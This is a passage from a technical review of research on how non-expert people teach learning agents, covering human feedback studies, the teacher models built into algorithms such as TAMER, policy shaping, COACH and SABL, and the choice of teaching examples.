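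The weakest method in the test compared each score with the average of the latest 20, and finished 6.07 points behind STEADY. It adapts quickly when a teacher's standards change, but it can label acceptable moves as bad during a run of good ones. Correcting too quickly for changing standards may therefore do more harm than the changes themselves. The test covered one simple task, and the agents learned from judgements of recorded clips, so no teacher saw or responded to the agent they were training.

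### What the teacher thinks the learner knows

In ordinary teaching the learner's behaviour does change, and teachers respond to what they think has gone wrong. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024), Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues showed people six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad. In two of them the robot added an ingredient correctly. In the other four it failed to grip a cup of tomatoes, spilled onions outside the bowl, poured from an empty cup, or added dishwasher pods to the salad. Participants marked the part of the video their feedback referred to. One group of 32 chose between judging the behaviour good or bad and giving an instruction such as "move to left". Another group of 30 typed feedback in their own words.

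Both groups marked shorter stretches of video when the robot had made a mistake, although the evidence was weaker for the second group, who typed. Mistakes also led the first group to instruct more and evaluate less, and the second group to write longer comments. Only the first group spent significantly more time on mistakes. Praise often refers to most of an attempt, while criticism tends to refer to a particular moment, so an algorithm that applies all feedback to the same number of past actions would misapply praise and criticism in different ways.

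The dishwasher pods were an exception. Participants rated this error the worst of the four, yet they responded to it with a plain "bad" more often than to the others. One participant explained that the problem was "not knowing a concept" and that movement instructions would not teach it. Others told the robot to pick up the right cup. These teachers explained the same mistake differently, and their explanations determined what they taught. A few people who typed comments encouraged the robot after a failure, with messages such as "you'll get it next time". An algorithm that checked only for a positive tone would count this as praise for missing the cup.

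Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied these explanations directly. They interviewed nine people watching an agent learn to cross a grid, then gave questionnaires to another 34. The second group watched a cleaning robot learn to find dirt without breaking vases, and a robot arm learn to push a box of medicine across a table. Participants saw clips from the beginning, middle and end of training and described the robot's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned.

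Participants judged progress well. Their estimates rose over time and reflected which robot was learning faster at each stage. They were less accurate about how the robots learned. One person thought the cleaning robot was "calculating the right path", although it used a simple form of Q-learning, which does not plan. An interviewee inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, but its reward did not include safety. Comments that the robot lacked knowledge were common early on and had almost disappeared by the last clips.

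Such beliefs could easily change a teacher's feedback. If a cleaning robot wanders away from the dirt, a teacher who thinks it is exploring may wait, while one who thinks it has forgotten its goal may punish it. Hilpert and colleagues did not let participants teach, because their feedback would have changed the behaviour they were describing. The study therefore shows what people believe about a learner, but not how those beliefs affect their feedback. The participants who explained their response to the dishwasher pods provide better evidence of that link, as does the earlier experiment in which people rewarded or punished the same step depending on the dog's record.

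If wrong beliefs about the learner lead to poor teaching, the learner could try to correct them. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) tested this with 101 people who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Participants taught by building two arrangements and marking the better one. They took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they could not see, so they soon lost track of what the robot knew. In some sessions, the robot began each of the participant's rounds by presenting two arrangements of its own, for example to show that it had already learned to put the cup on the right.

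The robot chose these examples either to summarise its current belief or to best correct what the teacher probably believed about it. The corrective examples produced a better final result than no examples, with an effect size of 0.30, meaning the average gain was about a third of the spread of gains between people. They also beat the summaries, with an effect size of 0.24. But the final result includes the second teacher's lessons. When Mirenzi and Admoni counted only the improvement during the participants' own rounds, the corrective examples still beat no examples but were not significantly better than the summaries. Telling teachers what the learner has understood seems to help a little, but there is less evidence that the message has to be tailored to them.

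### Consistent teachers who disagree

Even teachers with a clear goal and steady standards can give very different scores. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The player has to find three cards that are either all the same or all different in each of four features: number, shape, colour and fill. A wrong choice can be nearly right because it includes two of the three correct cards, or because it satisfies the rule for most of the features.

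Nine people gave partial credit only for correct cards, seven only for features that satisfied the rule, and 20 for both. They were consistent about it, and a simple formula based on these two measures explained an average of 84% of the variation in each person's scores.

The researchers then used each person's formula to score ten million simulated boards and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. On new boards, the networks found the right cards 62.9% of the time on average, but individual networks ranged from 3.2% to 100%. The simulated boards had only eight cards, so random guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time. The formulas contained no lapses of attention, and the correct answer ranks highest on both measures, so random error cannot explain the failures. Sensible, consistent scoring was not enough to train this kind of network well. People who knew more about machine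 learning did not produce significantly better networks, but that group had only 12 participants.

These networks learned from formulas. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) used human teachers to test *GUIDE*, a system for teaching agents in real time. They recruited 50 adults with no previous training in the games or the algorithms and told them only to assess how well the agent was doing as it learned. The games were a version of bowling, a search for treasure in a maze, and a chase after another character through a maze. The agent could see only part of each maze.

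In GUIDE, participants gave a continuous score by moving the mouse up and down over a panel while the agent played. GUIDE added this score to the game's own reward at every step and trained a neural network to imitate the person's scoring. After ten minutes the person stopped, and the network supplied the feedback for another ten. A later paper that reuses the data reports five minutes of human feedback for bowling. To allow for reaction time, the researchers shifted everyone's scores back by two seconds in bowling and one second in the mazes. They chose these delays by trying the games themselves.

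In bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. In the maze games, agents trained with GUIDE had success rates up to 30% higher than agents that used the same learning algorithm without a person. On average across all 50 trainers, they also did up to 40 percentage points better than an improved version of TAMER. The comparison with TAMER does not isolate the benefit of continuous scoring, because GUIDE's agents also received the game's reward, while the TAMER agents learned only from the person.

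Results varied from trainer to trainer. Before the games, everyone took six short cognitive tests of reflexes and the ability to line up objects by eye, predict a moving ball, rotate shapes mentally, fit shapes together, and recognise a maze from a video. The 15 people with the best scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. Zhang and colleagues also found that in the maze games, more trainers got their agents to the higher levels of performance with GUIDE than with the TAMER version, while in bowling the two were close.

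The strength of the link with cognitive ability is unknown, because the correlation coefficient printed in the paper lies outside the possible range of −1 to 1. *CREW* (2024), by three of the same researchers, supports the direction of the link. Among 50 people who trained the improved TAMER agents, test scores correlated positively with performance in all three games, and the correlation was clearly significant in the treasure game. Neither study shows that ability caused the better performance, since people who pay attention during the tests may also pay attention while teaching.

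Both studies found that people with faster reflexes trained better agents in the chasing game. Zhang and colleagues suggest that quick responses match the agent's actions more accurately. If so, part of the apparent difference in teaching ability comes from the algorithm. Someone who takes 1.6 seconds to respond may judge every move correctly, but a system that assumes a one-second delay will attach each judgement to a later move. Measuring each person's delay before training might reduce this disadvantage.

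### Comparing scores a few seconds apart

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed the recorded feedback from these 50 people and found that the same person often scored nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They attribute this to rising expectations. For example, a teacher may praise exploration early on but later want the agent to head for the treasure. The recordings do not rule out lapses of attention or mistimed scores, but the proposed solution specifically addresses shifting standards.

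Pref-GUIDE converts scores into comparisons between moments that are close together. It takes ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and compares every pair. If the person's standards have shifted everything in that window by some amount $b$, the shift disappears when one score is subtracted from another:

$$(f_A + b) - (f_B + b) = f_A - f_B$$

When two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, the method treats the moments as equally good, so that a slight movement of the mouse does not count as a preference. It then uses the pairs to train a model of the person's preferences, which guides the agent after the person stops giving scores. Performance fell noticeably when Ji and Chen removed either the short windows or the 5% margin.

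This method beat GUIDE in all three games when it used feedback from the 15 people who did best on the cognitive tests, but with feedback from all 50 it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game. Comparing nearby scores can correct for changing standards, but it cannot fix feedback from someone who has stopped paying attention.

Ji and Chen therefore added a second step, in which the models trained on all 50 people vote on which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Voting gave the best results in every game, and in the two maze games it beat rewards that experts had designed. It worked about as well with all 50 people as with the best 15. Individual quirks tend to cancel out, but a bias that most teachers share, such as a preference for praise, could remain. The method also needs many people to teach the same task, which is realistic for a company training one product but not for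 a family teaching its own robot.

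## Algorithms that learn from praise and criticism

An algorithm that learns from a person's feedback needs a *teacher model*, a set of assumptions about how the person's signals relate to what the person wants. When someone presses a "good" button, the algorithm could treat the press as a reward to collect, a measurement of approval, evidence that an action was right, or a sign that it was better than usual. Between about 2001 and 2017, researchers built algorithms on each of these interpretations, and recent systems for live feedback still use parts of those algorithms. Each algorithm can fail when a teacher does something its model leaves out.

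### Praise added to the environment's reward

When a task already has a reward, the simplest approach is to turn each comment into a number and add it on. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), tested a typical version:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + B(s,a)\,H(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the environment's reward and $H(s,a)$ is the stored feedback, which is $+r$ for "right" and $-r$ for "wrong". The weight $B(s,a)$ rises by 1 when the person comments on that action and otherwise shrinks slowly, so the environment's reward gradually dominates. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then maximises the total of $R'$.

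This assumes that praise adds up like points in a game, which is why the virtual dogs walked in circles. Even a teacher who makes no mistakes can cause a loop by missing a step. In the researchers' small version of Pac-Man, each step loses 1 point and eating all the food earns 500. Suppose "right" is worth 100 points, and the person praises Pac-Man for moving towards some food but looks away when it moves back. The stored praise counts again every time Pac-Man repeats the move, so each round trip earns about 98 points and six earn more than winning. When feedback was infrequent or wrong, Griffith and colleagues saw Pac-Man loop in this way, going back and forth between neighbouring cells until the ghost came near. In Frogger, a game about crossing a road, they had to keep $r$ at 1 to avoid endless loops.

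Designers can add rewards without changing the optimal policy if they give each state a value $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and reward the agent with an extra $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Without discounting, these extra rewards add up to zero over any loop, because the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. There is no reason to expect human feedback to follow this rule.

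Another solution is to let feedback influence the agent's choices without changing the values it learns. In *action biasing*, the agent picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + B(s,a)H(s,a)$, but learns $Q$ from the environment's reward alone. Knox and Stone compared eight methods in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* and a later paper, and according to Griffith and colleagues, action biasing was one of the two most reliable. Someone still has to choose how many points a comment is worth and how quickly its influence fades. When Griffith and colleagues moved to a larger Frogger board with 33,360 states, the settings that had worked on the small board made almost no difference to learning.

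In some tasks, the person's feedback is the only reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from 2011 in which a trainer gave an agent +0.5 or −0.5, and no feedback counted as 0. The agent learned useful behaviour from consistent feedback but did worse when it was inconsistent.

### TAMER: predicting approval

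TAMER, the method from the grid-world example, ignores the environment's reward and chooses each action only for the praise expected to follow immediately. It therefore has no incentive to go round in circles, but it relies on a teacher who thinks ahead and judges consistently.

In a small grid, an agent can learn a separate prediction for each action in each cell, but Tetris has too many arrangements of blocks for a person to comment on them all. Knox and Stone therefore described each move by a list of numbers, called features, and predicted the feedback as a weighted sum of these features, $w \cdot f$. The features recorded how a move would change the board, so a comment on one move also affected the predictions for similar moves on other boards. The predictions can be inaccurate as long as they rank the actions in the order the person would. Criticism also makes the agent explore, because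 it lowers the prediction for an action until another action has a higher one.

In fast tasks, TAMER has to combine these predictions with its estimates of how late the person's feedback is. In Mountain Car, for example, a car rocks back and forth between two hills to build up speed, choosing an action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press arrives just as an action ends, the probabilities that it refers to each of the last four actions are:

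| When the action happened | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago | 0.375 |

TAMER mixes the features of these actions in the same proportions, $\bar f = \sum_i c_i f_i$, and treats the press as a comment on the mixture:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[\,h - w \cdot \bar f\,]\,\bar f$$

Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents. For each task, at least a quarter of the trainers did not know how to program. After two practice runs, people's Tetris agents cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game. One algorithm that learned from the game alone needed 120 games to reach 50 lines, although others cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think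 they could improve the agent further. In Mountain Car, the four people without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. These results suggest that non-experts can help an agent learn quickly at first, but they do not show that non-experts can train it to the highest level.

TAMER can fail when a teacher starts to praise less. Suppose a robot should stay where it is, and several quick presses of "good" have raised the prediction for "stay" to 4, while the prediction for "go forward" is 3. The robot stays, and the person presses "good" only once, which counts as 1. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for "stay" falls to 4 + 0.5(1 − 4) = 2.5, so next time the robot goes forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real robot, which stopped staying beside a ball after they rewarded it mildly for staying. TAMER does not learn from silence, so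 giving no feedback would have done no harm.

Knox and Stone suspected that people expect more as an agent improves, and chose a learning method that could follow a changing standard. The method can update its predictions to match new feedback, but it does not account for the possibility that mild praise now means the same as strong praise earlier.

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) extended the method to agents that take a game's screen images as input. Learning from raw images with only occasional feedback is hard, so they first trained a network to compress the images and then reused stored feedback many times. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues report that the resulting agents played a bowling game better than their trainers did. This supports the idea that people can teach a skill beyond their own ability, at least in a game where good results are easy to recognise.

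### Policy shaping: counting evidence

Griffith and colleagues proposed policy shaping as a way to learn from comments without turning them into points. Their teacher knows whether an action is right, but each comment is accurate only with probability $C$. A teacher with $C = 1$ is perfect, and one with $C = 0.5$ gives useless, random feedback. Let $d$ be the number of "right" comments on an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was equally likely to be good or bad at the start, then

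$$\Pr(\text{good}) = \frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}$$

With $C = 0.7$, a comment of "right" is 7/3 times as likely after a good action as after a bad one. The first such comment raises the probability that the action is good from 50% to 70%. After three, it is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} = \frac{0.343}{0.370} \approx 0.93$$

Ten "right" comments and seven "wrong" ones give the same answer, because only the difference counts.

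The agent also learns from the environment's reward, and it multiplies the two sources of evidence. Suppose its own experience favours going up over going right by 60% to 40%, and a person has praised going right three times but said nothing about going up. The products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for up and 0.4 × 0.93 = 0.37 for right, so the agent goes right about 55% of the time. If its experience later favours going up by 99% to 1%, it goes right less than 2% of the time, even with the same comments. The person's influence therefore fades as the agent becomes more certain, without a separate setting to control it.

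Zhang, Torabi and colleagues group policy shaping with methods that treat feedback as reward. Griffith and colleagues' own description of policy shaping fits its formula better, because the agent never adds up praise over a sequence of actions.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, so that a person who misjudges an action once is no more likely to misjudge it the next time. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues later tested the method with 26 people, setting $C$ to 0.7. Their paper, *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, points out that people may well repeat a mistake. In the extreme case, a teacher makes up their mind about an action once and always gives the same answer. If that teacher praises an action, their second and third comments add nothing, so the true probability that the action is good stays at 70%, while the formula gives 93%. After ten comments the formula gives 99.98%,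 but the true probability is still 70%.

It is hard to tell from existing data how often this happens. In the robot experiment described earlier, people who judged the same clips twice agreed with themselves 76.3% of the time. Independent errors would produce that figure if people were right about 86% of the time. If they were right only 70% of the time, independent errors would produce 58% agreement, and people would have to have repeated many of their mistakes to reach 76.3%. The experiment did not measure accuracy, so either explanation is possible.

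Policy shaping also depends on a good estimate of $C$. Griffith and colleagues found that when a simulated teacher was right 80% of the time, an agent that assumed 55% learned almost as if it had no teacher. Assuming 100% sped up learning in their two games but is risky in general, because with $C = 1$ a single mistaken "wrong" rules out an action until a "right" cancels it.

All of Griffith and colleagues' results came from simulated teachers. When the teacher commented correctly on every action, policy shaping achieved 77% of the possible improvement over learning alone in Pac-Man and 45% in Frogger, while adding feedback to the reward achieved 54% and 11%. When the teacher commented half the time and 80% of its comments were right, policy shaping achieved 22% in Frogger, compared with 5% for adding feedback to the reward. In Pac-Man, policy shaping achieved 13%, compared with 17%, and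 results varied widely between runs.

People who praise improvement cause a further problem. A teacher might call a mediocre action "right" three times while the agent is doing badly, then "wrong" after the agent has learned a better one. Because the algorithm counts old and new comments equally, it takes three "wrong" comments to bring the estimated chance that the action is right back to 50%. The researchers' full version also assumes that each state has only one right action, so praise for one good action counts against another.

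### COACH: praise for doing better than usual

The COACH algorithm starts from the finding that people's feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving. It treats a comment as an estimate of the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s), \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

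In this example, a dog has three possible first steps. One leads across forbidden green tiles and has an action value of 0, another begins a long permitted route and has a value of 5, and the third begins the shortest permitted route and has a value of 10. The dog already behaves well after this step, so these values stay fixed. The table shows the advantage of each step at three stages of training. At each stage, the dog takes its usual step 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time.

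| Usual step | Average value $V$ | Green tiles | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green tiles | 0.75 | −0.75 | +4.25 | +9.25 |
| Long route | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Short route | 9.25 | −9.25 | −4.25 | +0.75 |

While the dog usually crosses the green tiles, the long route earns praise because it is better than what the dog usually does. Once the dog usually takes the short route, the long route earns criticism because it is now worse than usual. Praise for the short route falls from 9.25 to 0.75 as the dog adopts it. If the dog took the short route every time, $V$ would equal 10 and the advantage would be zero, so the teacher could stop commenting without causing the dog to unlearn the route.

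COACH uses the feedback $f$ to adjust the parameters $\theta$ that determine how likely the agent is to take each action:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)$ is the change in the parameters that would make the action more likely. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, and criticism moves them the opposite way. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ stops common actions from gaining just because the agent tries them more often. Suppose the dog usually crosses the green tiles but takes the long route once and receives +4.25. In a standard *softmax* policy, where actions with higher scores have higher probabilities, an update with a step size of 0.1 raises the probability of the long route from 5% to about 10%.

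#### What the guarantee asks of a teacher

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback is correct on average. This means the average feedback for an action must equal $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - v(s)$, where $v(s)$ can be any value that doesn't depend on the action. The advantage meets this condition.

The guarantee still holds under some human habits. Random errors average out, and a teacher who comments on only a random half of the actions slows learning without changing its direction. A preference for praise is also harmless in this basic version if the teacher adds the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state, because $v(s)$ absorbs it.

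The condition is demanding in other ways. The teacher has to judge long-term consequences, keep feedback in proportion across the whole task, and know how often the learner would choose each action. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that knowing this last part would require looking inside the learner, and that in practice teachers estimate its policy by watching it. Teachers who praise good actions but say nothing about bad ones do not meet the condition. The average trainer of the "alright" dog did not meet it either, because they criticised the dog for repeating its usual route.

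*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines other kinds of feedback. If teachers give the immediate reward for each action, or 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor $\gamma$. In one example, going left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$ and going right is worth 10. Going right is better when $\gamma$ is below 0.6, but COACH behaves as if $\gamma$ were 1 and goes left.

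Their version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, and they prove that it converges for all three kinds of feedback. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that a learner following the teacher's policy receives praise for ever, but the dog on the garden path stops training when it reaches the house. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a consistent teacher, walking straight home earns a discounted total of about 3.4, while walking the loop for ever earns about 7.0, so an algorithm that maximises this total can still learn to walk the loop.

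#### The robot and its trainer

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to give it −1, +1 or +4. To allow for reaction time, the algorithm applied each score to what the robot had been doing 0.198 seconds earlier, and gave progressively less credit to the actions before that. For −1 and +1, the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds going back. For +4, it took almost four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward nearly everything the robot had done in the session.

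The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three involved only a pink ball, which the robot learned to follow, to hide from, or to approach from a distance and back away from when close. In the fourth, it went back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. To teach the fifth, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then gave it feedback of +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three ball-only behaviours but failed at the other two, and in every case it tended to forget earlier lessons.

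The trainer was one of the paper's authors and used the teaching strategies that COACH was designed for. The researchers had also built the image features by hand for these objects. The demonstration shows that COACH can learn quickly from a skilled teacher on a real robot, but not how well non-experts would do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to deep learning. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues report that this version worked with raw images in the game Minecraft.

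### SABL: learning from silence

TAMER and COACH leave the agent unchanged when the person says nothing, but some people are silent for a reason. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), classified 227 people by when they gave feedback:

| Strategy | Comments on right actions | Comments on wrong actions | People |
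|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually | Usually | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Usually | Rarely | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Rarely | Usually | 6 |
| Inactive | Rarely | Rarely | 3 |

More than half were reward-focused, so their silence usually meant that the action was wrong. Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) makes use of this. It assumes that the person misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$, stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ after an action they think is right, and stays silent with probability $\mu^-$ after one they think is wrong. The chances of silence are then

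$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

Suppose a learner has four actions to choose from, gives each a 25% chance of being right, and assumes the teacher misjudges 10% of actions. A reward-focused teacher with $\mu^+ = 0.1$ and $\mu^- = 0.9$ is silent after 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones. If the learner tries an action and gets no feedback, the chance that it was right drops to about 7%. With a punishment-focused teacher, for whom the two values are swapped, the same silence would raise it to about 60%. Silence from a balanced teacher, with both values at 0.1, would leave it at 25%.

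SABL needs these probabilities as input, but a second version, I-SABL, infers them while it learns. Once explicit comments have made the right action clear in some situations, I-SABL can estimate whether the person tended to comment on right or wrong actions there. It then uses that habit to interpret silence in other situations, and alternates between improving its estimates of the habit and of the right actions.

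Loftin and colleagues tested SABL and I-SABL with university students and amateur dog trainers, who taught a virtual dog to chase rats coming from twelve places. In the first study, 71 of the 126 participants finished training at least one dog. SABL, set up for a balanced teacher, learned every correct response in 53% of sessions. Two algorithms that treated feedback as numbers did so in 17% and 19%. One of these ignored silence and was similar to TAMER. In the second study, 26 of 43 participants finished training at least one dog, and I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions against 23% for SABL. The researchers attribute SABL's lower score than in the first study to the larger share of dog trainers, who were more likely to be reward-focused.

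This is better evidence about ordinary teachers than the TurtleBot demonstration, but the task was much simpler. Each rat was a separate problem, and the dog's choice did not affect what happened next.

The model also assumes that a teacher's habits stay the same throughout training, but people praise correct actions less as a learner masters them. If a learner assumes it has the reward-focused teacher described above and is 99% sure that an action is correct, three silences in a row would reduce its confidence to about 51%. I-SABL could revise its estimate of the teacher's habits, but it fits one pair of probabilities to the whole session. If those habits changed halfway through, it would end up with an average that was wrong for both halves.

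### What later systems kept

Recent systems combine ideas from several of these algorithms. GUIDE adds people's mouse-controlled scores to the environment's reward and, like TAMER, learns to predict them. It avoids the problem of silence because the mouse always has a position, which gives a score. Pref-GUIDE compares nearby scores and so, like COACH, treats feedback as relative. Methods based on preference comparisons also learn a model of human judgement, but unlike TAMER, many then maximise its predicted reward over time.

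The choice of teacher model still matters when the feedback is perfectly consistent. Shah and colleagues gave three algorithms simulated feedback on a ten-by-ten grid. TAMER did badly when the feedback was the immediate reward, because it assumes the feedback already accounts for future consequences. It also did badly when the feedback was the advantage, although MacGlashan and colleagues had found in other simulations that it handled this kind well. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. A simulated test can therefore favour an algorithm because the simulated teacher matches its assumptions, even though human teachers depart from the assumptions of all three algorithms.

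| Algorithm | What it assumes about the teacher | How people depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback added to reward | Praise adds up like points, and the highest total comes from doing the task well | They praise correct steps within a loop and may miss the steps back |
| TAMER | The same action deserves the same feedback throughout training | They judge an action differently depending on how the learner has behaved, and praise it less once the learner has mastered it |
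| Policy shaping | Each comment says whether an action is right, with independent errors at a known rate | They praise improvements that are not the best action, and may repeat the same mistake |
| COACH | Average feedback matches the action's advantage over current behaviour | They criticise a learner for staying the same, and many rarely comment on wrong actions |
| SABL and I-SABL | The chances of silence after right and wrong actions stay fixed | They comment less on correct actions as the learner improves |

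## Examples and demonstrations chosen by non-experts

A person who teaches by example can choose what the learner sees, rather than only praising or criticizing what it does. A few well-chosen examples can replace dozens of careless ones. Non-experts usually don't know which examples a particular algorithm needs, so researchers have measured how close non-experts' choices come to the best possible ones.

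### The smallest sufficient set of examples

Suppose a robot has to learn which of 100 objects a person can grasp with one hand. The objects stand in a row from easiest to hardest, and people can grasp the first 60. The robot knows the row has a dividing line but not where it is. A teacher who knows the answer needs only two examples: object 60 is graspable and object 61 is not.

If the examples come at random, the robot can't be certain of the line until it has seen both of those objects, which takes 67 examples on average. After ten random examples, about 16 objects are still in doubt. A robot that chooses its own questions can ask about the middle object, rule out half the row and repeat, which takes at most seven questions. In general, according to the lecture slides *A Computational Teaching Theory*, the error is roughly $1/n$ after $n$ random examples and $1/2^n$ after $n$ well-chosen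 questions, while a teacher needs two examples.

A *concept* is a rule that sorts things into two categories, and a *concept class* $H$ contains every rule the learner considers possible. A *teaching set* for a concept $h$ is a set of labelled examples that fits $h$ and no other rule in $H$. An *optimal teaching set* is the smallest one, and its size is the *teaching dimension* of the concept:

$$TD(h,H) = \min\{\,|T| : h \text{ is the only rule in } H \text{ consistent with } T\,\}$$

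The answer depends on $H$ as well as on $h$. If the robot's $H$ also included hypotheses in which graspability depends on colour or age, objects 60 and 61 would no longer be enough.

### How close people come to optimal teaching

Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), asked 24 people to teach a robot called Simon what a "house" is, using paper shapes. A house is a pink triangle above a square. The sizes of the two pieces and the colour of the square don't matter. Each arrangement has six features (the colour, shape and size of each piece), and any of them might be part of the rule, so 64 rules fit the first house. The best strategy takes five examples:

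| Example | Label | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| A pink triangle above a square | House | 64 |
| The same, with both sizes and the square's colour changed | House | 8 |
| A house, except that the triangle is not pink | Not a house | 4 |
| A house, except that the top piece is not a triangle | Not a house | 2 |
| A house, except that the bottom piece is not a square | Not a house | 1 |

Six of the 24 people narrowed the possibilities to one rule, using an average of 10.7 examples. Nearly everyone began with a house, but only two people changed all three irrelevant features at once. About a third of the negative examples were as informative as possible. Most of the others differed from a house in too many ways or repeated information the robot already had.

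The robot performed better than these figures suggest. It classified new arrangements by a majority vote among the remaining rules, and 14 of the 24 people taught it to classify every arrangement correctly. The other ten stopped while it was still making mistakes.

In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon two concepts. Before the second concept, the researchers asked half of them to use as few examples and questions as possible, and explained the optimal strategy to the other half. Over the first five examples, the robot's average classification score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.52 in the first group and 0.72 in the second, compared with 0.82 for optimal teaching. But only two of the ten people in the first group and three of the ten in the second identified the exact rule, compared with eight of all 20 for the first concept. People trying to be brief often stopped too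 soon. Those who knew the strategy often changed the same feature twice, for example by replacing a yellow piece first with a pink one and then with a green one.

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) tested the idea again online with 160 people, using cartoon faces that had 8 or 16 features. An "angry" face, for example, had raised outer eyebrows and a downturned mouth. Half the participants got step-by-step guidance. The rest got none, but the researchers promised a bonus to whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples.

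| | No guidance | Step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People who identified the exact rule | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| People who taught optimally | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Accuracy after the optimal number of examples | 0.39 | 0.82 |

This learner was stricter than Simon. It gave an answer only when every remaining rule agreed and otherwise returned "not sure", which did not count as correct. Its accuracy of 0.39 therefore reflects frequent "not sure" responses rather than frequent wrong answers.

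Step-by-step guidance requires a known optimal strategy, and most learning problems don't have one. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore also tested a rule of thumb: vary the positive examples as much as possible, and choose negative examples that are nearly positive. In the face task, the rule helped less than step-by-step guidance, partly because people didn't know how many examples to give. It improved early accuracy in two other tasks, sorting pictures of polar bears from other animals and recognising a letter drawn with a mouse. The advantage disappeared by the end of the polar bear task, because there were only 50 pictures and even unguided teachers eventually showed enough of them.

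Advice of this kind needs testing on people. *Stop replacing salt with sugar!* (Kondylidis, Rafanelli and colleagues, 2025) proposes an order in which a person could give an agent examples to teach it to substitute ingredients in recipes. With 100 examples, the agent performed half as well as it did with the full training set of about 49,000. However, the examples came from a dataset, so the experiment could not show whether a cook could follow the order.

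### Why people start with the clearest cases

In the row of 100 objects, the best examples lie right beside the boundary. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), tested whether people choose such examples. They asked 31 people to arrange photographs of objects by how graspable they were and then teach the idea to a robot with as few photographs as possible. Twenty people began with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five with some other object, but none began at the boundary.

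Fourteen people started with examples from both ends of the range and gradually moved inward. Another 14 worked mostly from one end to the other. The remaining three, all from the group that could speak freely to the robot, showed only graspable objects. They explained why each object was graspable, so they may have thought counterexamples unnecessary.

Starting at the extremes makes sense if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. Suppose a teacher shows a cup that is just graspable and a box that is just too big. They barely differ in graspability, but they do differ in colour, material and use, so the learner could base its rule on any of these. A toothbrush and a building differ in those ways too, but the difference in graspability is much larger.

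Khan and colleagues worked this out for a learner that picks at random among all the single-feature rules that fit. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the true dividing line is at 0.5 on one of them. If the positive example is at $a$ on that feature and the negative one at $b$, the learner's expected error is

$$R = \frac{(\tfrac12-b)^2+(a-\tfrac12)^2+c}{2(a-b+c)}$$

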